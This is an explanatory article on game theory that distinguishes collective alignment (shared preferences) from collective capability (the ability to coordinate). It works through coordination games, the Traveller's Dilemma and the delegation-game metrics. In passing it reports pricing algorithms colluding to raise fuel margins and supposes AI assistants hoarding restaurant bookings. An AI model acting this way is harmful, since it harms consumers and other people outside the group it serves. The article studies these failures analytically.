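# Collective alignment and collective capability: why agents with identical preferences can still fail to coordinate

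## What it means for a group to agree and to be able to act on it

Collective alignment is the degree to which the members of a group, whom theorists call agents, have the same preferences over outcomes. Agents can be people, firms or computer programs. Collective capability is the degree to which a group reaches the best joint outcome open to it by any means, such as signals, conventions, talk or commitments. A group may do badly because its members want different things, but it may also do badly when they all want the same thing, because a common goal doesn't settle who does what, and when. This second kind of failure is usually called miscoordination. The subject developed in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. It has recently become a concern in AI research too, because developers now run many AI agents side by side.

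### A dropped phone call

In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis gave eleven examples of what he called coordination problems. In one, two people are cut off during a phone call and both want to keep talking. If both call back, each finds the other's line busy, and if both wait, nothing happens. They get through only if one calls while the other waits, and neither much cares who calls.

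A game consists of players, the strategies available to each, and a payoff for each player at every combination of strategies. A payoff is a number representing how much the player wants that outcome. In the case of the call, each player has two strategies, ring and wait, and we can set each player's payoff at 1 if the call resumes and 0 if it does not.

| | Receiver rings | Receiver waits |
|---|---|---|
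| **Caller rings** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Caller waits** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

"Caller" means the person who placed the original call, and the caller's payoff comes first in each pair. Welfare is the average of the players' payoffs, so it is also either 1 or 0.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only its own. Two cells in the table are Nash equilibria in which the call resumes. Both give the pair the best possible outcome, so neither player can tell from the payoffs which one to aim for. If the caller aims for "I ring, you wait" and the receiver aims for the reverse, both ring.

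Players can also use a mixed strategy, which gives each option a probability. Suppose each person tosses a fair coin to decide whether to ring or wait. The call then resumes half the time, so expected welfare is 1/2. This is also a Nash equilibrium, because when one person rings with probability one half, ringing and waiting are equally likely to succeed for the other, and neither gains by switching. Both people have the same preferences and perfect individual capability, which measures how close an agent comes to its best available response given what the others do. Together they still get only half the welfare they could have had.

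Lewis showed that whether the two people in the phone call need to do the same thing or different things depends on how one describes their options. If the options are "ring back if and only if you placed the original call" and "ring back if and only if you did not", the pair succeeds exactly when both choose the same one. The phone call is then a matching game, in which two players each pick one of *k* options and both get 1 if the picks match and 0 if they do not. Here *k* is 2. Players who pick at random match with probability 1/*k*, so with ten options they fail nine times in ten.

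In his blog post *a useful rule*, the law professor Michael Froomkin (2008) passed on Richard Wolpert's remedy, which is that whoever placed the call rings back and the other person waits. If both follow it, welfare rises from 1/2 to 1. Nobody's preferences have changed, so collective alignment is unchanged and the whole gain is in collective capability. The rule could become a convention, meaning one of several workable patterns of joint behaviour, which each member follows because the others do. The opposite rule would work equally well.

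### Identical preferences and symmetric ones

The phone call is a common-interest game, meaning that all players rank all outcomes, and gambles over outcomes, in the same way. Agreement about gambles matters because two friends may both rank a dry picnic above a museum and a museum above a wet picnic, and still disagree about what to do when there is an even chance of rain. The economist Thomas Schelling (1980) made the general point in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, that players who agree on the whole ranking may disagree about whether one outcome is better than a fifty-fifty chance of the outcomes just above and just below it.

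People more often confuse identical preferences with symmetric ones. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, illustrate this with a prize that two agents want but only one can win. The agents have the same kind of goal, and swapping them would not change the description of the game, so their preferences are symmetric. But their preferences are not identical, because the outcome one agent ranks highest is the one the other ranks lowest. Teammates who can win a prize only as a team have identical preferences.

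The available actions also don't determine whether agents' interests agree, because the same actions can carry different rewards. Schelling gave the example of Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty, who are on separate trains, can't communicate, and must each choose whether to get off at the next station. If Holmes is rewarded when they get off at different stations and Moriarty when they get off at the same one, their interests are directly opposed. If both are rewarded for getting off at the same station, whichever it is, their interests coincide. If both want to meet but each gains more from meeting at a different station, they have something to bargain over.

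People rarely have identical preferences. Hammond and colleagues observe that two players on a sports team both want to win, but each may also want to score the winning point. AI developers can give every copy of a system the same goal, but copies do not always share a goal. If a company runs fifty copies of a system to repair one large program, the company is the principal (the person or body on whose behalf an agent acts), and all fifty copies pursue the same outcome. But suppose two customers each tell a copy of the same assistant to get "me" the last table at a restaurant. The programs and instructions are identical, but the copies' preferences conflict because "me" refers to two different people.

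Alignment comes in degrees, and writers on coordination usually require much less than identical preferences. Lewis asked only that common interest predominate, meaning that payoffs differ much less between players at any one outcome than they do between outcomes. Hammond and colleagues treat two self-driving cars on the same road as having approximately the same goal, because a collision would harm each car far more than a risky overtaking manoeuvre could benefit it.

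### The prisoner's dilemma

The best-known game with conflicting preferences is the prisoner's dilemma. In the version in LibreTexts' *Some Classic Simultaneous Move Games*, two players each choose to cooperate or deviate. They get $4 each if both cooperate and $2 each if both deviate. If only one deviates, that player gets $6 and the other gets $1. Deviating therefore pays more whatever the other player does: $6 rather than $4 if the other cooperates, and $2 rather than $1 if the other deviates. So both players deviate and get $2 each, when they could have had $4 each by cooperating. Although the game is symmetric, the players' preferences conflict because each player's favourite outcome is the other's least favourite.

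Hammond and colleagues point out that in a common-interest game, one agent can announce what it will do and the rest can follow, because the leader has no reason to lie and the others have no reason to deviate. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who hears "I will cooperate" still does better by deviating, and so does the player who made the promise. An enforceable contract that fines each deviator $3 would lead both players to cooperate. Against a cooperator, a player would then get $3 by deviating and $4 by cooperating. Against a deviator, the player would lose $1 by deviating and gain $1 by cooperating.

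*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) holds the agents' original preferences fixed and counts contracts, norms and institutions as part of their collective capability. One could instead say that the fine replaces the game with a different one. On that approach, the only thing to do in a true prisoner's dilemma is to defect, and agents with better means of cooperating would never have faced one. The paper considers this approach but does not adopt it, because it conflates what the agents want with what they can do jointly.

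Hammond and colleagues note that some decision theorists have argued that an agent facing a sufficiently similar opponent should expect it to make the same choice, and should therefore cooperate. If that contested argument is sound, two copies could reach the $4 outcome even though their preferences conflict. In the phone call, however, their similarity would be a disadvantage. Two programs that apply the same fixed rule to the same information will both ring or both wait, forever, unless they can use some difference between them, such as which one placed the call.

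### Four combinations

High and low alignment can each go with high and low capability.

| | High collective capability | Low collective capability |
|---|---|---|
| **High collective alignment** | Two people rowing a boat across a lake adjust their strokes until they row in rhythm. | Campers set out to find wood for a shared fire, and all walk off in the same direction. |
| **Low collective alignment** | A buyer and a seller want different prices, agree on one, and sign a contract. | Diners reserve tables all over town and cancel late, so tables stand empty while other people search for one. |

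Lewis used both the rowers and the campers as examples, taking the rowers from David Hume. The shared fire is added here to make the campers' preferences identical. The rowers have an advantage unrelated to motive, because each can feel the other's stroke and correct for it, whereas the campers choose once and then can't see each other. The diners come from Hammond and colleagues, who worry that an AI assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes and let its user decide later. Each user gains by this, but if enough of them do it, everyone is worse off.

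Both shortfalls can also occur together. Sourbut and colleagues imagine two self-driving cars that each choose between a motorway, worth 6 to a car that has it to itself, and a seafront road, worth 2. If both take the motorway, congestion reduces each car's payoff by 3; if both take the seafront, it reduces each payoff by 2. The motorway is the better choice for each car whatever the other does, so both take it, and welfare, measured as the average payoff, is 3. Sending one car each way would give payoffs of 6 and 2, raising welfare to 4. The lost point of welfare is a failure of capability, and the cars could recover it by taking turns on the motorway, which would give each an average of 4. Each car's ideal is worth 6, but planning and communication can't give both cars that payoff, because they can't both have the motorway to themselves. The remaining gap of 2 comes from the conflict between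 their preferences.

### Where the distinction comes from

Game theorists were slow to take an interest in players who agree. John Nash proved in 1950 and 1951 that every game with finitely many strategies has an equilibrium if players may randomise. According to the Nobel Prize (2005) background paper on his work, Schelling took on the complementary task of working out the equilibria of interesting classes of games and asking whether they helped explain real interactions. Most of the theory he inherited concerned pure conflict. Schelling complained that R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, in a standard 1957 text, dismissed coincident preferences as trivial and treated players who shared them as a single individual.

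His answer was that players with the same preferences are still several people, each of whom has to guess what the others will do, knowing that the others are guessing too. He placed games on a spectrum. At one end was pure conflict, and at the other the pure coordination game, in which players "win or lose together". Everything in between he called mixed-motive. One experiment he cited, by O. K. Moore and M. I. Berkowitz, shows why the single-individual treatment breaks down. Two teams of three played against each other by telephone, with all six telephones on one line and no codes arranged in advance. Teammates had identical interests, but they could not act as one person, because their opponents heard every word. (How people in such a position manage to converge at all is the subject of Schelling's theory of focal points.)

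Writers on AI drew a similar distinction, starting from a single agent. *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (Christiano, 2018) calls an AI aligned with its operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants, even if, like a well-meaning human assistant, it fails. Individual alignment, the match between an agent's preferences and those of its principal, is therefore distinct from individual capability. A self-driving car is misaligned if it takes the motorway because it doesn't share its passenger's preference for the view of the sea. If it shares that preference but miscalculates the route, it is aligned but lacks the capability to do what the passenger wants.

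Sourbut and colleagues extended this split to groups. In their delegation game, each of several principals hands its decisions to one agent, and the agents then interact. Failures can occur between an agent and its principal or among the agents, and in both cases the cause can be poor alignment or poor capability. This gives four properties, and they show that any one can vary while the other three stay fixed. They describe collective capability as the extent to which agents can work together to "overcome their differences in preferences", which is a little misleading because it suggests that agents with the same preferences don't need it. Their formal measure also includes the losses that occur when agents with a common interest land on a poor equilibrium, as the two coin-tossers do.

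*When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (2026) argues that a group of AI agents can fail at a task even when each agent is capable and together they hold enough information to solve it. This can happen because the information never becomes accessible to the group or because nobody keeps the shared record up to date.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of multi-agent systems into three categories, based on what the agents want and whether anyone wants them to cooperate. These categories do not correspond one-to-one with alignment and capability.

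Miscoordination is the simplest failure to classify. The agents have the same or nearly the same goal but fail to cooperate, so collective alignment is high and collective capability is low.

They use "conflict" to mean any outcome in a mixed-motive setting that lies off the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes at which nobody can gain without someone else losing. This is broader than the everyday meaning because it covers an overfished lake as well as a war, but narrower because it excludes mere differences in preference. A buyer and seller who sign a contract have different preferences and may well end up on the frontier. Players who both defect in the prisoner's dilemma end up off it, because both would gain from mutual cooperation. Conflict in this sense therefore requires both low alignment and a shortfall in capability, so one could try to reduce it by improving either.

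Collusion is cooperation where people wanted competition. German petrol stations began to adopt price-setting algorithms widely in 2017, and Hammond and colleagues cite investigations that found a 28% rise in margins in markets with two competitors. The sellers' collective capability is high here, and drivers pay higher prices as a result. The sellers may be rivals who found a way to avoid undercutting each other, or their interests may have been complementary from the start, so collusion is compatible with more than one level of collective alignment. It is a failure because of its effect on people outside the group, which neither collective alignment nor collective capability measures.

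### Other uses of "misalignment"

Many authors call any failure of coordination a misalignment, which obscures the difference between the two callers and the two prisoners. Even Hammond and colleagues, who keep the categories separate, define miscoordination as a case in which agents "cannot align their behaviours". The callers fail to align their behaviours in this sense, though their preferences are identical.

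*Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) classifies conflict, collusion and miscoordination as multi-agent alignment failures. *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (2025) includes differences in agents' capabilities and profiles among the sources of misalignment. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), collective alignment concerns whether interacting agents "remain aligned as a group". The paper's concern is the harm the group may do to others, whether or not its members agree.

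*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) uses "collective misalignment" in a sense even further from shared preferences. The experimenters ran groups of 50 copies of a language model, Gemma-3 27B. At each step they picked one agent at random, told it the opinions of all the others, and asked which of two opposing opinions it supported. Groups that began evenly split moved consistently towards one of the two. Groups that began with a large enough majority for the other opinion moved to that one instead. The paper calls this second outcome collective misalignment because the group has departed from where it would have gone from an even start. Yet the agents in those runs end up largely agreeing with one another, so if opinions can stand in for preferences, their collective alignment is high.

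## Measuring agreement and ability separately

Writers use "misalignment" to mean many things, so it helps to have definitions precise enough to compute. Sourbut and colleagues provide them for their delegation game, in which each principal hands its decisions to one agent. One table lists the agents' payoffs for each combination of actions, and a second lists the principals' payoffs.

In the example of the two self-driving cars, the passengers are the principals, and their payoffs differ from the cars'.

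| | Second car: motorway | Second car: seafront |
|---|---|---|
| **First car: motorway** | cars 3, 3; passengers 2, 3 | cars 6, 2; passengers 3, 3 |
| **First car: seafront** | cars 2, 6; passengers 4, 6 | cars 0, 0; passengers 3, 0 |

With both cars on the motorway, the passengers average 2.5. They would average 5 if the first car took the seafront instead. Part of the loss arises because the first car doesn't share its passenger's preference for the seafront, and part because the two cars get in each other's way. To separate these losses, the paper scores each agent's individual alignment and capability and the group's collective alignment and capability, all from 0 to 1.

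### Alignment as a distance

Raw payoffs are no use for comparing preferences, because many sets of numbers describe the same preferences. A car whose payoffs all doubled, or all rose by 5, would still make the same choices. Sourbut and colleagues therefore put every player's payoffs on a standard scale by subtracting a central value and dividing by a measure of size.

In their worked example, the central value is the midpoint between the player's highest and lowest payoffs, and the size is the largest number left after subtracting it, ignoring signs. The first car's payoffs, read row by row from the table, are 3, 6, 2 and 0. Subtracting the midpoint, 3, leaves 0, 3, −1 and −3. Dividing by the size, also 3, gives 0, 1, −1/3 and −1.

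An agent's individual alignment is 1 minus half the largest gap between its standardised payoffs and its principal's at any one outcome. The first passenger's standardised payoffs are −1, 0, 1 and 0, and the largest gap from the car's is 4/3, so the car's alignment is 1/3. The second car's alignment with its passenger is 5/6.

For collective alignment, the paper compares each agent with an imaginary agent that cares only about the group's welfare:

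CA = 1 − Σᵢ (mᵢ / M) × d(g, vᵢ)

- CA is collective alignment, and Σᵢ means "add up over all agents".
- vᵢ is agent *i*'s standardised payoffs.
- mᵢ is the size of agent *i*'s payoffs after subtracting the central value, and M is the sum of these sizes. An agent with more at stake therefore has more weight.
- g is the imaginary agent's payoffs. To find them, add up all the agents' payoffs, each less its central value, and divide by M.
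- d is the distance between two sets of payoffs.

For the cars, g is 0, 1/3, 1/3 and −1. Each car's preferences differ from g by at most 2/3, so collective alignment is 1 − 2/3, or 1/3. Two agents with identical preferences would score 1 because both would match g exactly. If their preferences were exactly opposite and their stakes equal, the preferences would cancel out, making g zero everywhere, and the agents would score 0.

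The score depends partly on how one measures distance. The authors chose the largest gap because it gives clean numbers, but it can overstate disagreement. Under that choice, the $4-and-$2 prisoner's dilemma scores exactly 0, although both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual deviation. In their simulations the authors instead subtract the average payoff and use ordinary straight-line distance, under which only exact opposites score 0. On that basis the dilemma scores about 0.08 and the cars about 0.35. (The paper does not calculate these three figures; they come from applying its formula.)

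The distance covers every outcome, including ones the agents would never reach. A measure of alignment that counted only likely outcomes would partly measure capability, because which outcomes are likely depends on how capable the agents are.

### Capability as a share of what is on offer

An agent's individual capability measures how good its choice is, given what the others do, on a scale from 0 for its worst available response to 1 for its best. If the worst response would earn an agent 20 and the best 120, and it earns 110, its individual capability is 0.9. The measure does not depend on how the agent chooses or why it falls short.

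Collective capability needs a baseline for what the agents would get without any special ability to work together. Sourbut and colleagues adapt the price of anarchy, a measure Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou introduced in 1999, which compares the best possible outcome with the worst Nash equilibrium. The agents have collective capability CC if their welfare is at least

E + CC × (B − N)

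- B is the highest welfare that any combination of strategies gives.
- N is the welfare in the worst Nash equilibrium.
- E is the welfare in the worst approximate equilibrium, in which each agent may fall short of its best response by as much as its individual capability implies.

When every agent is perfectly capable, E equals N. Collective capability is then the share of the distance from the worst equilibrium to the best outcome that the agents are guaranteed to cover.

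For the cars, N is 3 and B is 4. Their collective capability is 0 if they get 3, 0.5 if they can guarantee 3.5, and 1 if they take turns on the motorway. Their collective alignment is 1/3 in all three cases because the payoff table is the same. Each measure can vary without the other because alignment is a property of the game and capability is a property of how the agents play it.

The definition of individual capability causes a problem when the best outcome isn't an equilibrium. A car that takes its turn on the seafront is choosing its worse response, so the definition, read literally, would give it an individual capability of 0. To avoid this, the appendix fixes each car's individual capability in advance and then analyzes what the pair can achieve together. Individual capability therefore has to mean how well an agent responds when left to itself.

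### Scoring a game of pure agreement

The matching game isolates collective capability because the players have identical preferences. Sourbut and colleagues don't score this game, so the scores here are a new application of their definitions. With ten options, collective alignment is 1, and the best possible welfare, B, is also 1.

Suppose both players pick at random. Each option then has a one-in-ten chance of matching the partner's choice, so neither player can do better by choosing differently. Both have an individual capability of 1, and their welfare is 0.1. No equilibrium is worse, because every player must choose at least one option with a probability of one tenth or more, and a partner giving its best response will pick an option at least that likely. N and E are therefore both 0.1. The players have gained nothing over the baseline, so their collective capability is 0.

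Now suppose that with probability *q* both players see a shared signal, such as a light beside one of the options, and that otherwise neither sees it. They follow the signal when it appears and pick at random when it doesn't. Their welfare is

q + (1 − q)/10 = 0.1 + 0.9q

The best outcome is 0.9 above the worst equilibrium. The players' outcome is 0.9*q* above that equilibrium, so their collective capability is *q*. When they get a signal in half the rounds, they match in 55% of rounds on average, and their collective capability is 0.5. Their individual capability is still 1, because following the signal is the best response to a partner who follows it.

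The score measures improvement over a baseline, so it is a poor guide to how often a group succeeds. The two people who toss coins to decide whether to ring back get through half the time, while the two who pick at random succeed one time in ten. Both pairs have a collective capability of 0 because each is in the worst equilibrium of its game.

Although the paper refers to overcoming differences in preferences, a footnote explains that the formula can also capture coordination failures between agents with identical preferences, because it uses the worst equilibrium as its baseline.

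### When preferences are almost identical

If agents have identical preferences, the best outcome is always an equilibrium. No agent has a reason to move away from it, because no other outcome is better for any of them. However, the group may fail to find it in the first place.

This can stop being true as soon as preferences differ slightly. Sourbut and colleagues first use a prisoner's dilemma to show that a game's only equilibrium can lose almost all the available welfare even when every agent is individually capable and perfectly aligned with its principal. This is not surprising, because the players in a prisoner's dilemma have strongly conflicting preferences. In Lemma 4, they use the Traveller's Dilemma to obtain the same result with nearly identical preferences.

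*The Traveler's Dilemma*, a Scientific American article by the economist Kaushik Basu, explains a game he devised in 1994. An airline has damaged identical antiques belonging to two travellers, Lucy and Pete. A manager asks each to write down a whole number of dollars from 2 to 100, without conferring. If the numbers match, both receive that amount. If they differ, the person who wrote the lower number receives that amount plus $2, and the other receives the lower amount minus $2. If Lucy writes 46 and Pete writes 100, she gets $48 and he gets $44.

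If both write 100, each gets $100. But if Pete writes 100, Lucy can get $101 by writing 99. If Pete expects that, he does better by writing 98, and the same reasoning applies at every number down to 2. In the only equilibrium, both write 2 and get $2 each.

The travellers' preferences hardly conflict, because their payoffs never differ by more than $4 on a scale from $0 to $101. Their collective alignment is 0.96, measured with the same distance as for the cars. In the family of such games in Lemma 4, collective alignment approaches 1 as the travellers get more numbers to choose from, but so does the share of welfare lost in the only equilibrium.

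*Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* offers another way to measure the gap between equilibrium and optimum.

That 2011 paper defines a game's selfishness level as the smallest weight each player must put on everyone's total payoff, on top of its own, for a best outcome to become an equilibrium. In the Traveller's Dilemma with a bonus of *b* dollars, the level is (b − 1)/2, or 1/2 for the $2 bonus. A traveller who drops from 100 to 99 gains $1 but reduces the pair's total by $2, so dropping is no longer worthwhile once each traveller values a dollar of the total at 50 cents.

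The table compares three games on both measures. The scores are new calculations from the two papers' definitions, except for the alignment score for the cars and the selfishness level of the Traveller's Dilemma.

| Game | Collective alignment | Welfare in worst equilibrium | Best possible welfare | Selfishness level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two cars | 0.33 | 3 | 4 | 1/2 |
| Traveller's Dilemma | 0.96 | 2 | 100 | 1/2 |
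| Matching game, ten options | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |

The cars are much less aligned than the travellers, but they lose 25% of the best possible welfare, while the travellers lose 98%. The cars and the travellers have the same selfishness level. The matching game has a selfishness level of 0 because its best outcomes are already equilibria, so the selfishness level cannot detect miscoordination.

Identical preferences would help the travellers, but would not guarantee that they both write 100. Suppose they agree to pool their money and split it equally. The bonus and penalty then cancel, and each receives the lower of the two numbers. Writing 100 is now an equilibrium, but so is every other matching pair of numbers, including 2 and 2. If Lucy expects Pete to write 2, she gains nothing by writing more. The worst equilibrium still pays each of them $2, but they no longer need a binding agreement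 to keep to 100. Each only needs to be confident that the other will write it too.

Not every small disagreement has such large effects. In the matching game, a player with a slight preference for one option would still not abandon a match, because a mismatch loses a full point. Small disagreements matter in the Traveller's Dilemma because undercutting by one dollar costs less than the bonus it earns. If the bonus were below $1, nobody would gain by undercutting a claim of $100. Lemma 4 shows that no level of alignment below 1 guarantees a good equilibrium in every game, but it does not show that near-agreement usually fails.

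People also do much better in this game than they would at the equilibrium. Scientific American reports that Tilman Becker, Michael Carter and Jörg Naeve had 51 members of the Game Theory Society play the original version against one another, with a real-money prize. Of the 45 who submitted a single number, only three chose 2, while 33 chose 95 or more. If two players both write 100, each earns $1 less than the best response would, so their individual capability is still 0.99 by the paper's definition. A small departure from perfect self-interest is therefore enough to recover almost all of the money lost at the equilibrium.

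Monica Capra and colleagues ran the game with students at the University of Virginia, who could claim between 80 and 200 cents. The only equilibrium was 80 whatever the bonus, yet the average claim was 180 with a bonus of 5 cents and 120 with a bonus of 80 cents. The formula for collective alignment gives about 0.92 for the first version and 0.43 for the second. Here the degree of alignment was a better guide to behaviour than the equilibrium. When the students played repeatedly, claims fell towards 80 if the bonus was large and rose towards 200 if it was small.

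### How the losses add up

Theorem 1 in the delegation paper combines the measures into an upper limit on the principals' loss, meaning the gap between their best possible welfare and what they get:

loss ≤ (4K/n) Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + r[(N − E) + (1 − CC)(B − N)] + R

The term (4K/n) Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) accounts for poor alignment between agents and their principals. IAᵢ is the individual alignment of agent *i*, pᵢ is the size of its principal's payoffs, and *n* is the number of agents. K is a constant that depends on the chosen distance and equals 1 when distance is measured as the largest gap.

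The rest of the limit depends on how the agents interact. N − E is the welfare that the agents can lose through individual errors, and (1 − CC)(B − N) is the welfare they lose through limited collective capability. Both are in units of the agents' welfare, so *r* converts them into the principals' units. R is a remainder that allows for agents whose payoffs are scaled differently from their principals'. For a suitable *r*, R is zero if every agent has the same scale relative to its principal, or if the agents' collective alignment is 1.

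The paper's appendix doesn't apply this formula to the cars, but we can. Suppose both cars are individually capable and both take the motorway. With *r* set to 2/3, poor alignment between cars and passengers contributes about 2.33, individual error 0, collective capability 0.67 and the remainder 0.67. These add up to a limit of about 3.67, while the passengers actually lose 2.5. In the matching game, if we treat the players as their own principals, the limit equals the actual loss. With a signal half the time, the limit is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and the players achieve a welfare of 0.55 out of a possible 1.

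The remainder matters because perfect scores for individual alignment, individual capability and collective capability don't guarantee the best result for the principals. For example, two agents might have to choose between two plans. The first plan is worth 10 to the first agent and nothing to the second, while the second plan is worth nothing to the first agent and 6 to the second. Together, the agents choose the first plan because its total value to them is higher. But if the first agent's principal values the first plan at only 1, and the second agent's principal values the second plan at 6, the second plan has the higher total for the principals. This can happen even though each agent ranks the plans exactly as its principal does. The paper proves only that such agents reach an outcome at which no principal can gain without another losing.

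Proposition 7 uses collective alignment to bound the gap between the best possible welfare and the ideal in which every player gets its favourite outcome at once. For the cars, both the gap and the bound are 2. High collective alignment means that a good outcome for everyone exists, but the agents may have no way of reaching it. This is how the travellers can be so closely aligned and still do so badly.

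Individual errors can also do far more damage in a group than when an agent acts alone. By Lemma 5, for any permitted size of error, there is a game in which the worst equilibrium is ideal for everyone but the worst approximate equilibrium is close to the worst possible outcome. The following game, constructed for this report to illustrate the lemma, gives both players the same payoff in each cell.

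| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| **B** | 1 | 0.99 | 0 |
| **C** | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A is the best choice whatever the other player does, so the only equilibrium is for both to choose A and get 100. If both choose B, each gets 0.99 but could have had 1 by switching to A, so each has an individual capability of 0.99. Together they lose more than 99% of the available welfare. Each player's error is small only when compared with the most it could get while the other player also chooses B. In many games, errors like these lose less welfare, and Sourbut and colleagues give a tighter limit for games in which every approximate equilibrium is close to an exact one.

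### Simulations and estimates

The authors generated random delegation games to see how the measures behave in ordinary games. They varied one measure at a time and held the others at 0.9. At each step they drew 25 games with about ten outcomes each. For each game, they averaged the principals' welfare over the outcomes consistent with the chosen scores.

Welfare rose with all four measures. The alignment measures had more effect than the capability measures, which the authors attribute to the ease of coordinating in small games. The pattern held in further runs with up to about 1,000 outcomes, though the theoretical limits became looser.

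These simulations check the mathematics but show little about how real agents fail. No agent learned or decided anything, and the program selected outcomes using the definition of collective capability, so higher capability was bound to help. The simulations also covered only pure strategies, in which players don't randomise, because there is no practical way to find every approximate equilibrium in mixed strategies. This restriction removes the failure in the matching game, because the only equilibria left are the ten perfect matches. The worst equilibrium is then also the best outcome, so higher collective capability can't improve the result.

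The measures are harder to apply when nobody knows the full payoff table. An observer who sees a sample of outcomes and payoffs can estimate alignment fairly directly by comparing payoffs across the sample. Capability is harder to estimate because it depends on how the agents' results compare with results they could have had, which the observer may never see. An observer who sees agents only when they work together also can't tell how well each would do alone, and vice versa.

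Proposition 8 therefore assumes that the observer sees the agents act both alone and together, and that no payoff is negative. The lowest welfare seen when they act together, divided by the highest, gives an upper limit on collective capability. For individual capability, the observer divides each payoff an agent got when acting alone by the best payoff seen for that agent against the same choices by others, and takes the lowest ratio.

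These limits can be very loose. Suppose the two cars have a collective capability of 0, and the observer sometimes sees both on the motorway and sometimes sees them on separate roads. Their average welfare varies between 3 and 4, so the upper limit is 3/4. If they always take the motorway, the ratio is 3/3 and the limit is 1, which gives the observer no information. The proposition rules out this second case by assuming that the agents eventually produce every outcome consistent with their capabilities. In tests on 100 random games at each of several sizes, the authors found alignment far easier to estimate than capability.

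Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, separated failures to cooperate from failures of competence by automating one side of an exchange between language-model agents.

### Clashing conventions

The measures have trouble with one of the most familiar coordination failures. Two drivers meet on a narrow road, and one always keeps left while the other always keeps right, as each learned at home. Each gets 1 if both keep left or both keep right, and 0 otherwise. Their preferences are therefore identical, but their habits make them fail every time. One would expect them to score well on individual capability and badly on collective capability.

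The definitions give a different result. Keeping left is the worst possible response to a driver who keeps right, so the first driver's individual capability is 0, and the same is true of the second. An approximate equilibrium now permits any strategy, so E falls to 0. The drivers' welfare and collective capability are also 0. N is 1/2, the welfare from choosing sides at random, so Theorem 1 divides the total loss equally between individual error and limited collective capability.

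The driver who keeps left would have had an individual capability of 1, without being any different, if the other driver had come from the same country. The paper defines individual capability as the best response to what others actually do, so an agent must know, or correctly guess, what its partner will choose. In a coordination problem, the agent may have no way of knowing this. The measures can separate the two kinds of capability when the players pick at random, because every response to a random partner is equally good, but not when the players follow incompatible rules.

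A possible remedy appears in the paper's footnotes, which mention that one could replace best responses and equilibria with rationalisability. Under this weaker standard, a choice is acceptable if it is the best response to some reasonable belief about the others. Keeping left is the best response to the belief that the other driver will keep left, so both drivers would have an individual capability of 1. The worst outcome of acceptable choices is a clash, with welfare 0, and the drivers do no better than that, so their collective capability would be 0, as expected. The change would also alter the baseline in the matching game, where two players picking at random among ten options would score 0.1 instead of 0.

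Even with rationalisability, the model would give agents a single set of payoffs and have no separate measure of losses due to private information, which arise when each agent knows something the others need.

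## Choosing between equally good plans

Two drivers heading toward each other may crash if one keeps left and the other keeps right. Both want to avoid a crash, but they can't work out from that alone which side to keep to. They need to expect each other to follow the same rule, and much of the theory of coordination is about where such matching expectations could come from.

### Focal points

Schelling used the example of a man who loses his wife in a department store when they haven't agreed where to meet. She will go wherever she predicts he will go, but her prediction depends on what she thinks he predicts about her. They could both reason like this forever without settling on a place. Yet such couples often find each other, because one spot strikes both of them as obvious, and each is sure that it strikes the other that way too. Schelling called such a clue a focal point. It gives each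 person a basis for guessing "what the other expects him to expect to be expected to do".

A focal point has to be unique as well as prominent. The couple can't rely on meeting at the lost-and-found counter if the store has several. Schelling also asked people to imagine that they had parachuted into unfamiliar country with identical maps and had to find each other. Most chose the house when the map showed one house and many crossroads, and the crossroads when it showed one crossroads and many houses. Two people who each pick one of three similar houses at random will meet only a third of the time, even if a house is more striking than a crossroads.

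The players must also notice the same things. Two people lost on a circular plain might both walk to its centre, but on an irregular plain only two mathematicians would expect to meet at the centre of gravity. Schelling thought that imagination mattered as much as logic here, and that poets might do better than logicians. Focal points are awkward for game theory because they depend on features that a payoff table leaves out. The parachutists' payoffs depend only on whether they meet, so the table gives them no reason to prefer the house.

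### Conventions

Lewis called an outcome salient if it stands out from the others, and he treated past success as one way of standing out. A couple who met at the lost-and-found counter last time have some reason to expect each other there again.

Precedents can be ambiguous, though. Suppose Ann phones Ben, the line drops, and Ann rings back. The next day Ben phones Ann and the line drops again. The rules "Ann rings back" and "the original caller rings back" both fit what happened the day before, but now the first requires Ann to ring and the second requires Ben to. Further cases would help, because the two rules would soon give different answers and only one would match what people had done.

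Lewis had seen this happen in his hometown of Oberlin, Ohio, where the telephone system used to cut off every local call after three minutes. Residents soon settled on the rule that the original caller rang back. The rule lasted about a decade, until the cut-offs stopped. Lewis noted that other rules would have worked almost as well, such as having the older person ring back.

His first definition of a convention had three parts. A regularity in how people behave in a recurring situation is a convention if everyone conforms to it, everyone expects everyone else to conform, and everyone prefers to conform on condition that the others do. Lewis later refined this and added common knowledge, which means that everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. In the refined version, a regularity is a convention if the following are true and are common knowledge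 in the population:

- Everyone conforms to the regularity.
- Everyone expects everyone else to conform.
- Everyone has approximately the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions.
- Everyone prefers that all conform, as long as at least all but one do.
- There is an alternative regularity, incompatible with the first, that everyone would prefer all to follow if at least all but one followed it.

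Lewis eventually allowed for occasional exceptions. A convention in this sense persists because each person's conformity gives the others a reason to conform. People need not have agreed to it, and they may have first coordinated by luck.

Some philosophers think Lewis's account of convention is too demanding. Tyler Burge imagined an isolated society whose members believe, for religious reasons, that theirs is the only possible language. Their language still seems to be a convention, even though they know of no alternative. Margaret Gilbert objected that conventions concern what people should do, and that a social circle might have a convention of sending thank-you notes that few members still follow. Neither objection affects Lewis's explanation of how mutual expectations sustain a pattern of behaviour.

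However, Lewis's account doesn't explain why a group would settle on a good convention rather than a bad one. He accepted that hunters might have a convention of catching rabbits separately, even though they would all eat better if they hunted stags together.

### The Hi-Lo game

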